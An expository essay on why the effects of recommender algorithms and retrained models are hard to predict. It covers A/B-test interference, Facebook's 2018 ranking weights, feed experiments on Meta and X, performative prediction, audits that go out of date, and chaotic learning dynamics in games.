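Anthropic's engineers could eventually reproduce the bug because they had a copy of the faulty program. A social media company has a copy of its own program but not of the people who write and read the posts, and the behavior it cares about depends on both. It therefore has to test changes on real users, usually starting with a small share of them. These tests work well for many changes, but they can be badly misleading when the change is to a *recommender*, the program that chooses what each user sees and in what order.

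### Scores and weights

A typical recommender collects the posts it could show a user, predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways, and sorts the posts by a weighted sum of these predictions:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reaction) + *w*₃ × P(comment) + …

Each P is a probability predicted by a machine-learning model, and each *w* is a weight chosen by the company. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and an emoji reaction a weight of 5. With invented probabilities for two posts, raising the weight of a comment from 5 to 30 has this effect:

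| | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(comment) | Score, comment = 5 | Score, comment = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| Political jibe | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The jibe ranks above the photo once the weight of a comment exceeds 10. An engineer can do this calculation for every post on the platform before changing the weight, so the immediate effect of the change is not opaque.

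The later effects, which the formula does not include, are much harder to calculate. Users who see more jibes will comment on different posts, and the model will learn from those comments. Those users may also start following other accounts, which changes the posts the recommender can choose from. People who write posts will notice which ones do well and write more like them.

### What a 1% test can miss

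In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its product (the treatment group) and others to the old one (the control group), then compares the two groups' average results. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), the comparison gives the true effect of a full release if no user's outcome depends on which version other users get. Statisticians call this condition the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA) and a violation of it *interference*.

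The blogger squidgetx, who used to work at a social media company, explains the assumption with two medical examples. A patient's response to an operation doesn't change if other people have the same operation. But a small antibiotic trial would not reveal that resistant bacteria spread once everyone takes the drug.

The same thing can happen with a feed. In an invented example, every user reads 100 posts a day and spends 30 seconds on each ordinary post. The company tests a ranking that favors provocative posts.

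| | Ordinary posts | Provocative posts | Seconds per provocative post | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 80 | 20 | 36 | 52 |
| New ranking, 1% test | 70 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| New ranking, after full release | 40 | 60 | 28 | 48 |

The test shows a gain of about 2%, and the company releases the change. Creators then produce more provocative posts, many of them bad, and users tire of them. Time on the platform ends up 8% below where it started.

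The creators had no reason to do this during the test. Provocative posts got 50% more views from users in the treatment group, but those users were only 1% of the audience, so total views of such posts rose by 0.5%. Running the test for longer would not have helped. A test on half of all users would have raised total views of those posts by 25%, which might well change what creators do. But both groups would then see the new posts. The control group's feed would get worse too, so comparing the two groups would miss part of the damage.

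Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, express the problem as a difference between two quantities. Let Y(*r*, D) be the average result for users who get ranking *r* when D is the mix of users, posts and creators on the platform. Then

full effect = Y(new, D_new) − Y(old, D_old)

test result = Y(new, D_test) − Y(old, D_test).

In the example, the full effect is 48 − 52 = −4 minutes, but the test result is 53 − 52 = +1 minute. The test overestimates the effect by 5 minutes because D_test is almost the same as D_old.

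Tests can also underestimate the benefit of a change. At the gaming platform Roblox, where Zheng and Zhao work, tests of a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect, but analyses after each of two releases showed an improvement. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format once it was live. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after release than in tests. Zheng and Zhao expect tests to favor the old version more often than not, because the whole platform has adapted to it. They give no figures for either case, so it is hard to tell how large the errors were.

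Two rankings can also interfere with each other through their training data. If both are trained on everyone's clicks, each benefits from data generated by the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a test that gave some countries a ranking that boosted recent content. Among the countries that kept the old ranking, engagement with the boosted items was higher in those whose users watched or read much the same content as users in the treated countries. Training each ranking only on its own group's data removes this link, but both rankings then have less data and may perform worse, possibly by different amounts. It also doesn't prevent interference through creators, who still post for both groups.

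### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would give priority to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. The company's data scientists never really worked out why.

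Facebook's new point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

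Facebook had not predicted how the people who wrote posts would respond. That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. In an April 2019 report, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A small test before the release would almost certainly have missed this, because a party has little reason to change its posts when the new ranking affects only 1% of its readers.

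It is less clear how much the parties changed. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018 than before, which fits the complaints. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting takes place elsewhere.

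Facebook's spokespeople answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This is true but doesn't address the narrower complaint that the new weights rewarded attacks. The evidence for that complaint is fairly good. There is much less evidence about how much political debate changed as a result, because there was no version of Facebook with the old weights to compare against.

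Facebook could still change the weights without knowing how large the effect would be. In spring 2020, it reduced a boost for posts about politics and health that seemed likely to be reshared in long chains, after early tests showed that reducing it limited the spread of false content. By October 2020, it had also lowered the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 0. A year later, the head of social media for Confederation, a far-right Polish party that does well with emotional posts, told the Post that the party hadn't noticed much difference.

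### Eight copies of the same market

Researchers need several copies of the same population to find out how much an outcome depends on luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created such copies in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They used a website, often called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

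Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. Visitors saw only the counts from their own world. The worlds therefore had the same songs, rules and starting point, and their visitors differed only by chance.

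The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 10%, 4% and 1% of the downloads in three worlds would have differences of 6, 9 and 3 points, which average 6. As a baseline, they repeatedly split the visitors who saw no counts into two random halves and compared the halves. The worlds with visible counts differed from one another more than these halves did. Popular songs were also more popular in those worlds, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who saw no counts.

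The experiment ran twice, and the second version is close to a change in ranking. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who saw download counts got a single column sorted by popularity, with the most popular song at the top. Success became more unequal and harder to predict, even though anybody can completely understand this ranking rule. The switch from a grid to a column may have contributed to these changes.

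Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability "inherent to the process", because knowing more about the songs or the visitors would not remove it. Early downloads attract later ones, so small accidents at the start can grow, as with the first few balls in the urn model of policing. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a forecaster could rule out some outcomes. Someone who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order and with what tastes might also be able to predict the most popular song, but no company knows this beforehand.

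The result also shows how explanations made afterwards can mislead. An investigator with the download logs from one world could trace how a song took the lead, but might also conclude that it won because of its qualities. Only comparing that world with the other seven would show that the song could easily have lost, and an investigator studying Facebook has no other worlds to compare.

### The 2020 election studies

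Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known experiment on feeds around the 2020 US election. For three months, they replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting users with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023).

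These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. In a companion study described by Princeton SPIA (2023), researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months and again found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

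The 2018 complaints about reshares were mainly about what parties and publishers chose to write. The companion study doesn't refute them, because removing reshares from a few thousand feeds doesn't change what gets written, and the people in the experiment still saw posts written for a platform that rewarded reshares. The chronological feed has a similar problem. As squidgetx points out, a page can post as much as it likes when an algorithm will pick out the best, so users who lose the algorithm see everything it posts. If all feeds had always been chronological, much of that material might never have existed.

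Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group did not see Facebook's usual feed. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

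If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share would otherwise have been roughly 78% of the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76). It would still have been lower, but by 22% rather than 41%. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods don't quite match, so the real figure could be well above or below this. The null result on attitudes is also harder to interpret, because the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

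Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the researchers said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor at *Science*, which had published the study, thought no correction was warranted.

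The dispute then widened to include who controls such research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who both worked on the 2020 studies, rejected the charge that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that reliance on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Outsiders still cannot work out how much the emergency changes affected the results because, as Bagchi and colleagues note, the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

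### Experiments on X

Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a platform's help. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they report paying 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023.

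About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched from it to the ranked feed became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged and moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. But switching the ranking off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their opinions. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their *affective polarization*, which is the difference between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

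A likely reason for the asymmetry is that people kept the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the null result from 2020, because Facebook's users had also spent years with a ranked feed before the researchers turned it off. They can't rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to what they see.

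Other researchers changed the ranking themselves, using browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users, which *Science* published in 2025. A language model flagged political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others for a week.

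Users who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar in size even though the changes in exposure were very different, and both estimates are uncertain (the plausible range for the first is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees). The results are good evidence that seeing fewer of these posts makes people feel warmer toward the other party and seeing more makes them feel colder, but they don't reliably predict how much a particular change in exposure would matter.

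Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Their extension worked on X, Facebook and Reddit at once and used one of five alternative rankings. Some moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from a politically balanced set of outlets. Averaged over all five, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Seven of the ten outcomes chosen in advance, including political knowledge and support for partisan violence, showed no significant change. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

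The new rankings reduced average daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. An effect measured correctly on one platform can therefore be a bad forecast for another. Northwestern University (2026) reports that Bluesky users with a redesigned feed saw less toxic political content than those with an engagement-based feed and enjoyed the platform just as much.

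### From individual feeds to the whole platform

All of these experiments measure what happens to a person whose feed changes while nearly everyone else's stays the same. This is enough to show that ranking can affect opinions and to help someone decide which feed to use. But changing a few thousand feeds gives politicians and publishers no reason to write differently, so the experiments don't measure how their writing would change if everyone's feed changed.

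Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate the effects of changing the feed for everyone. They expect those effects to be larger than the ones they measured and in the same direction, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts, and creators would have a reason to be constructive. They could be right, but Facebook also expected its 2018 ranking weights to improve conversations, and creators found that attacks earned more points. If a platform rewarded posts that a language model rated as compassionate, some creators would surely learn to write insincere posts that earn the rating.

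A company could learn more by releasing a new ranking in only some countries, so that most creators in those countries would face the new rule for most of their audience. It would need many countries in each group, because a difference between two countries might be due to chance even if they had been identical at the start. In Music Lab, worlds with identical songs and rules produced different hits. The countries would also have to be fairly isolated from one another, but Brennan and colleagues' test suggests that a ranking's effects can cross borders. Researchers can make as many copies of a simulated platform as they like, but they have to show that its users behave like real ones.

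## Co-adaptation and explanations that go out of date

A simulation that matches a platform's users this year may not match them next year, because users and creators learn from the platform while it learns from them. In *co-adaptation*, several learning systems each adjust to the others' current behavior. An explanation of one of them can be correct at first and false a few months later, even if nobody has edited any code.

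Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. An electricity company's demand forecasts, for example, may fail in an unusually cold winter. But when a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In both cases, engineers may see only that the data have drifted, and they usually retrain the model. Retraining lets the electricity model catch up, but the bank's retrained model sets new interest rates, which change the data again.

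### The Lucas critique

Economists knew a version of this problem long before machine learning was common. Their statistical models showed that output was higher and unemployment lower when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Some concluded that permanent inflation would permanently lower unemployment. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the models could not support this conclusion because their equations summarize decisions people make under the current policy. If the policy changes, people's best decisions change, and so do the equations.

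Lucas imagined sellers who see the price in their own market but cannot tell whether their product is in demand or all prices are rising. In simplified form,

output above trend = *s* × *b* × (actual price level − expected price level),

where *b* is how strongly sellers respond to a better relative price, and *s* is the share of the variation in unexpected price changes that comes from their own market. If inflation has been 2% for years, a year at 5% raises output. If the government then keeps inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect it, the difference in brackets returns to zero, and the gain disappears. An erratic policy also changes *s*. When the two sources of surprise vary equally, *s* is 1/2. Tripling the variance of the general price level lowers it to 1/4, which halves the response that economists had measured.

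The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment by assuming firms would treat it as permanent. Lucas calculated that a one-year credit, after an average of five years without one, would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much, because firms would hurry to use it. He expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

He accepted that the same models made good short-term forecasts, because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent data. How much the critique matters has to be measured in each case. Keynesian economists later tested for such shifts in behavior and disputed that these shifts explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s.

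### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining catches up with its own effects. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Their *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data that result when a model with settings θ is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

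θₙ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₙ),

where the loss is a penalty for errors. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most they can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
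- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss. If it is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so new data cannot easily move that model far.
- **β** is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the settings or the data. If it is high, a small shift in the data can pull the model a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

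In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number *t*, and predicting *t* moves the average outcome to *a* + *e*·*t*. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the size of *e* is below 1. The best prediction for any set of data is its average, so each round gives

*t*ₙ₊₁ = *a* + *e*·*t*ₙ.

The prediction stops changing when *t* = *a* + *e*·*t*, which means *t* = *a*/(1 − *e*). Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this point by *e*. If the absolute value of *e* is above 1, the distance grows, and the prediction never settles unless it starts exactly at this point.

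Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers would default if it charged nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add 0.8 points to the default rate. The stable prediction is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10%. The first model is trained on data from before the bank charged for risk, so it predicts 2%.

| Round | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
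| 3 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 8.9% |
| 20 | 9.9% |

An observer at round 3 might explain that the model predicts 4.9% because 4.9% of such borrowers default. This accurately describes the training data. By round 10, however, the prediction has risen to 8.9%, even though the bank's code and the borrowers' circumstances have not changed. The observer has also misjudged the cause, because the bank's previous prediction contributed 2.9 of the 4.9 percentage points at round 3. By round 10, it contributes 6.9 of the 8.9.

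The explanation would have lasted much longer if borrowers had been less sensitive. With *e* at 0.1, the predictions would settle at 2.22% and would match that figure to two decimal places by the third round.

A stable model can still be a bad one. At 10% the bank's prediction is accurate, but four-fifths of the defaults would not have happened without the extra interest.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding, and if any one fails, retraining may never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0. The usual losses for neural networks do not have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for neural networks too, but only with stronger assumptions about how the data respond.

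### Several learners at once

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. That assumption fails if a competitor's model is learning from the same people. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, therefore let each learner's data depend on everyone's models. They proved that joint retraining converges if ρ < 1, where

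ρ = √[Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²].

The letters have different meanings here. For learner *i*, γᵢ is the sensitivity of its data to all the models together, βᵢ is the most a change in the data can alter the slope of its loss, and α is now the curvature. Since the formula adds a term for every learner, ρ can exceed 1 even if each term is small.

Narang and colleagues mention map apps, whose travel-time forecasts affect which roads drivers take. Suppose a road takes 30 minutes when two apps both forecast 30, and each extra minute in either forecast sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the actual time by 0.6 minutes.

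| Round | Forecast if one app retrains and the other stays at 30 | Forecast if both start at 31 and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 24.8 |

When only one app learns, *e* is −0.6 and the forecast settles, but when both learn, ρ is 1.2 and the swings grow. They could not grow indefinitely, since the formula gives a negative travel time by round 20. Either company could test its own app against a fixed rival and conclude that retraining was safe.

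The order of retraining matters here, as it did for the page selling kettles. If the two apps took turns retraining, each using data collected since the other's last update, both forecasts would settle at 30.

### How quickly findings expire

Some explanations go out of date because people act on them. A *recourse explanation* tells a rejected applicant what to change before applying again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their GitHub activity. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that post changes automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the company's model may give it no weight after retraining.

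Simulations of this effect covered several settings, including one based on real college admissions data. Two common methods of giving advice recommended changing a sign of ability rather than a cause of it. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed that advice dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. Advice to change only causes stayed valid in every simulation, but it can still fail. In a constructed example, applicants who earned a degree on the model's advice were rejected after retraining because the model had also used GitHub activity to decide who needed advice.

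This is the clearest evidence that adaptation can make an explanation false, but the applicants were simulated and all of them complied. Studies of deployed systems measure how long explanations stay accurate in practice, but it is harder to identify why they stop being accurate.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. Facchini gave the fourth, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, the same prompts again. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over White American names from 0.30 to zero. The overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain,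 although no single change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same results for GPT-4.1, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 in that time.

All sixteen runs, with models from five companies, favored founders from elite universities, but the form of the preference could change between versions of a model. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave them much more money. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, while the difference in amounts shrank by about two-thirds. An auditor who relied on the old report would have focused on the amounts, when the preference now showed up mainly in which founders got funded.

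Facchini found that providers promise zero to six months' notice before retiring a model, whereas New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Providers replaced some models and may have changed how they ran others, but nothing suggests that the models had adapted to one another.

TikTok is a better candidate for co-adaptation, since its recommender, users and creators all respond to each other. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky et al., 2025) repeated earlier audits with automated accounts, including one from more than three and a half years before. Following a creator had been the strongest influence on what an account saw, but in the repeat it was how long the account watched a video. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier audit.

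Part of the difference may come from the method. The researchers had to rewrite the code and update the topics, and a different measure of similarity could reverse some findings. TikTok's records also lacked most of the accounts' likes and follows, so the recommender may never have received them. The study is good evidence that an old audit is unreliable, but it can't show how much TikTok itself had changed.

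Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, stop being useful when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this with a saturation index, which was 0.92 for the mathematics test Math-500, a level it classes as very high. The index was 0.99 for LiveBench, even though that test uses recent questions so that models won't have seen them in training. Developers try to raise their scores on popular tests and researchers replace the tests that stop working, so the two groups adapt to each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether this cycle is speeding up, and declines to estimate a half-life for benchmarks.

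*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that static assessments of leading AI companies can go out of date within days or weeks, and proposes certificates that lapse after a material change. A complete new audit after every change would be expensive. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests the cheaper approach of reusing task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts, and collecting new evidence only for claims about the model's outputs.

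### Explaining the learning process instead

One could reply that the observer at the bank should have explained how the model learns. That explanation would not have gone out of date, because *a* and *e* never changed. By round 3, the observer had enough data to calculate both. A prediction of 2% had led to a default rate of 3.6%, and a prediction of 3.6% had led to 4.88%. Raising the prediction by 1.6 points had therefore raised defaults by 1.28 points, so *e* is 1.28/1.6 = 0.8, and *a* is 2%. From these the observer could have calculated the 8.9% at round 10 and the final 10%.

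This reply is right if incentives are stable and learning converges to a single outcome. Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy, that economists could hope to forecast how people would respond to a fixed and well-understood rule, but not to a series of improvised decisions.

An account of the learning process is less helpful if the same process can lead to different outcomes, as it did for the Q-learning sellers. If learning never settles, even a correct account may not be enough for a long-range forecast, because small errors in the starting values can grow.

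The process can also be hard to identify from one company's data. Suppose an engineer at one of the map apps does the observer's calculation with that app's own forecasts. The forecasts were 31, 28.8 and then 31.44 minutes, and the actual times after the first two were 28.8 and 31.44. The engineer would conclude that each extra minute in the forecast cuts the trip by 1.2 minutes. The true figure is 0.6, and the rest comes from the rival app, which was changing its forecast at the same time. The estimate gives correct predictions while both apps keep retraining together. If the rival stops, the estimate overstates the effect by a factor of two, for the reason Lucas gave in 1976.

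## Chaos, irreducibility and undecidability

Anyone who knew both map apps' rules and first forecasts could calculate every later forecast without running either app. The third premise of the argument for opacity is that many systems offer no such shortcut. Three obstacles to prediction, known from mathematics and computer science, bear on this premise. In a chaotic system, a small error about the starting state soon ruins a forecast. In a computationally irreducible system, even someone who knows the starting state exactly cannot find the outcome much faster than by running the system. If a question about a system is undecidable, no method answers it correctly in every case, and running the system for any length of time may not settle it either.

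### How fast errors grow

A chaotic system leaves nothing to chance, yet tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate of this growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance *d*₀ apart, then after *t* rounds the distance between them is about

*d*ₜ ≈ *d*₀ e^(λ*t*),

until it is as large as the system allows. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos in a system whose values stay within fixed limits.

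Suppose λ is 0.1 per round, and a forecaster knows a seller's probability of charging a high price to within one in a million. The error reaches 0.1 after ln(100,000)/0.1 ≈ 115 rounds. Each thousandfold improvement in the forecaster's precision would extend the forecast by only ln(1,000)/0.1 ≈ 69 rounds.

This is less of a problem for software than for the weather. A program's state is a finite string of digits, so its owner can copy it exactly, and a copy that receives the same inputs will follow the same path however chaotic the system is. Chaos mainly affects people who have to estimate the state, such as a seller who sees a rival's prices but not the scores behind them. It can also make a copy diverge if the second machine rounds differently. With an exponent of 0.1, a difference in the sixteenth decimal place will make the two runs clearly disagree after about 345 rounds.

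### Learning to play rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in a game that children play. Their two players repeat rock-paper-scissors and gradually shift toward whichever moves have been paying off. For the first player, the rule is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [(*Ay*)ᵢ − *x*·*Ay*].

- ***x*ᵢ** is the share of the time that the first player chooses move *i*.
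- ***y*** is the list of the second player's three shares, and ***A*** is the table of the first player's payoffs.
- **(*Ay*)ᵢ** is what move *i* earns on average against *y*.
- ***x*·*Ay*** is what the first player earns on average over all three moves.

A move becomes more common if it does better than the player's average and rarer if it does worse. The second player follows an equation of the same form. Biologists use such equations, known as *replicator dynamics*, to describe competing species. The equations also describe a common type of learning algorithm when its steps are very small.

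At the game's equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. Sato and colleagues varied the payoff for a tie, in which the first player gained ε points and the second lost ε. When ε was 0, the players' choices followed a regular pattern and never settled at the equilibrium. For other values, the outcome depended on the players' starting mix of moves. In the runs below, the second player began with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The first began with 50% rock, a little paper, and scissors for the rest. The table gives the largest Lyapunov exponent per unit of time, with values too small to distinguish from zero shown as 0.

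| First player's initial share of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ε at 0.5, learning is chaotic if the first player starts with 4% paper and regular if that player starts with 5%. In this type of chaos, there are regular paths arbitrarily close to every chaotic one, so the table's results don't imply a simple threshold between the two. Sato and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether an arbitrary starting point will produce a chaotic or a regular path. Each player's long-run average payoff is easy to predict, however, because it is the same as at the equilibrium on every path, chaotic or not.

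They also suggested why chaos might be common among good learners. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit it. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated algorithms will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, because neither leaves a pattern to exploit. The players in their model could not extrapolate, so the simulations don't test this conjecture. If it is true, making each algorithm better at predicting its rivals could make the whole market less predictable.

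### Games with fifty moves

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players each had 50 possible moves, and the payoff for every combination came from a bell curve and then stayed fixed. Each player kept a score *Q*ᵢ for every move and updated it by

*Q*ᵢ ← (1 − α) *Q*ᵢ + average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current mix of moves.

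The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*ᵢ). The memory loss, α, is 0 if old payoffs count as much as new ones and 1 if only the latest round counts. The intensity of choice, β, determines how strongly the player favors the moves with the best scores. The correlation between the players' payoffs, Γ, is −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss and 0 if the payoffs are unrelated.

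Galla and Farmer saw three kinds of behavior. Some pairs of players reached a *fixed point*, where their strategies stopped changing. Others repeated a cycle, and others were chaotic. Which one occurred depended mainly on Γ and on the ratio α/β:

- **Short memory (high α/β) and strongly opposed payoffs** usually led to a single fixed point. Enough memory loss leads to one for other payoffs too, because the players eventually forget where they started.
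- **Long memory and payoffs that were unrelated or only partly opposed** led to cycles or chaos.
- **Long memory and shared interests** lead to many possible fixed points, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. This case comes from a later summary by Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*.

In the most chaotic games, the probability of a move could fall to 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player used it often. A forecaster looking at past play could easily have concluded that the player would never use such a move again.

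Yet Galla and Farmer could predict fairly well which games would settle. They derived an approximate boundary between stable and unstable learning for games with an unlimited number of moves, and it agreed well with their simulations. Someone who knows α/β and Γ can therefore tell whether a typical game of this kind is likely to be chaotic without running it, even though the path is unpredictable.

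Sanders and colleagues found that the range of conditions that reliably leads to one fixed point also shrinks toward nothing as players are added. They had to rely on mathematics because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. Real payoffs have a structure, however. A shop that undercuts its rivals usually sells more, and a road gets slower as more drivers use it. The result would be worrying for markets with many algorithms if their payoffs were like random numbers instead.

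### Forgetting can prevent chaos

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied a game with exactly that structure. A large population chooses between two roads every day, and each road's cost is proportional to its traffic. If *x* is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share *x*′ follows from

ln[*x*′/(1 − *x*′)] = (1 − σ) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] − *a*(*x* − *b*).

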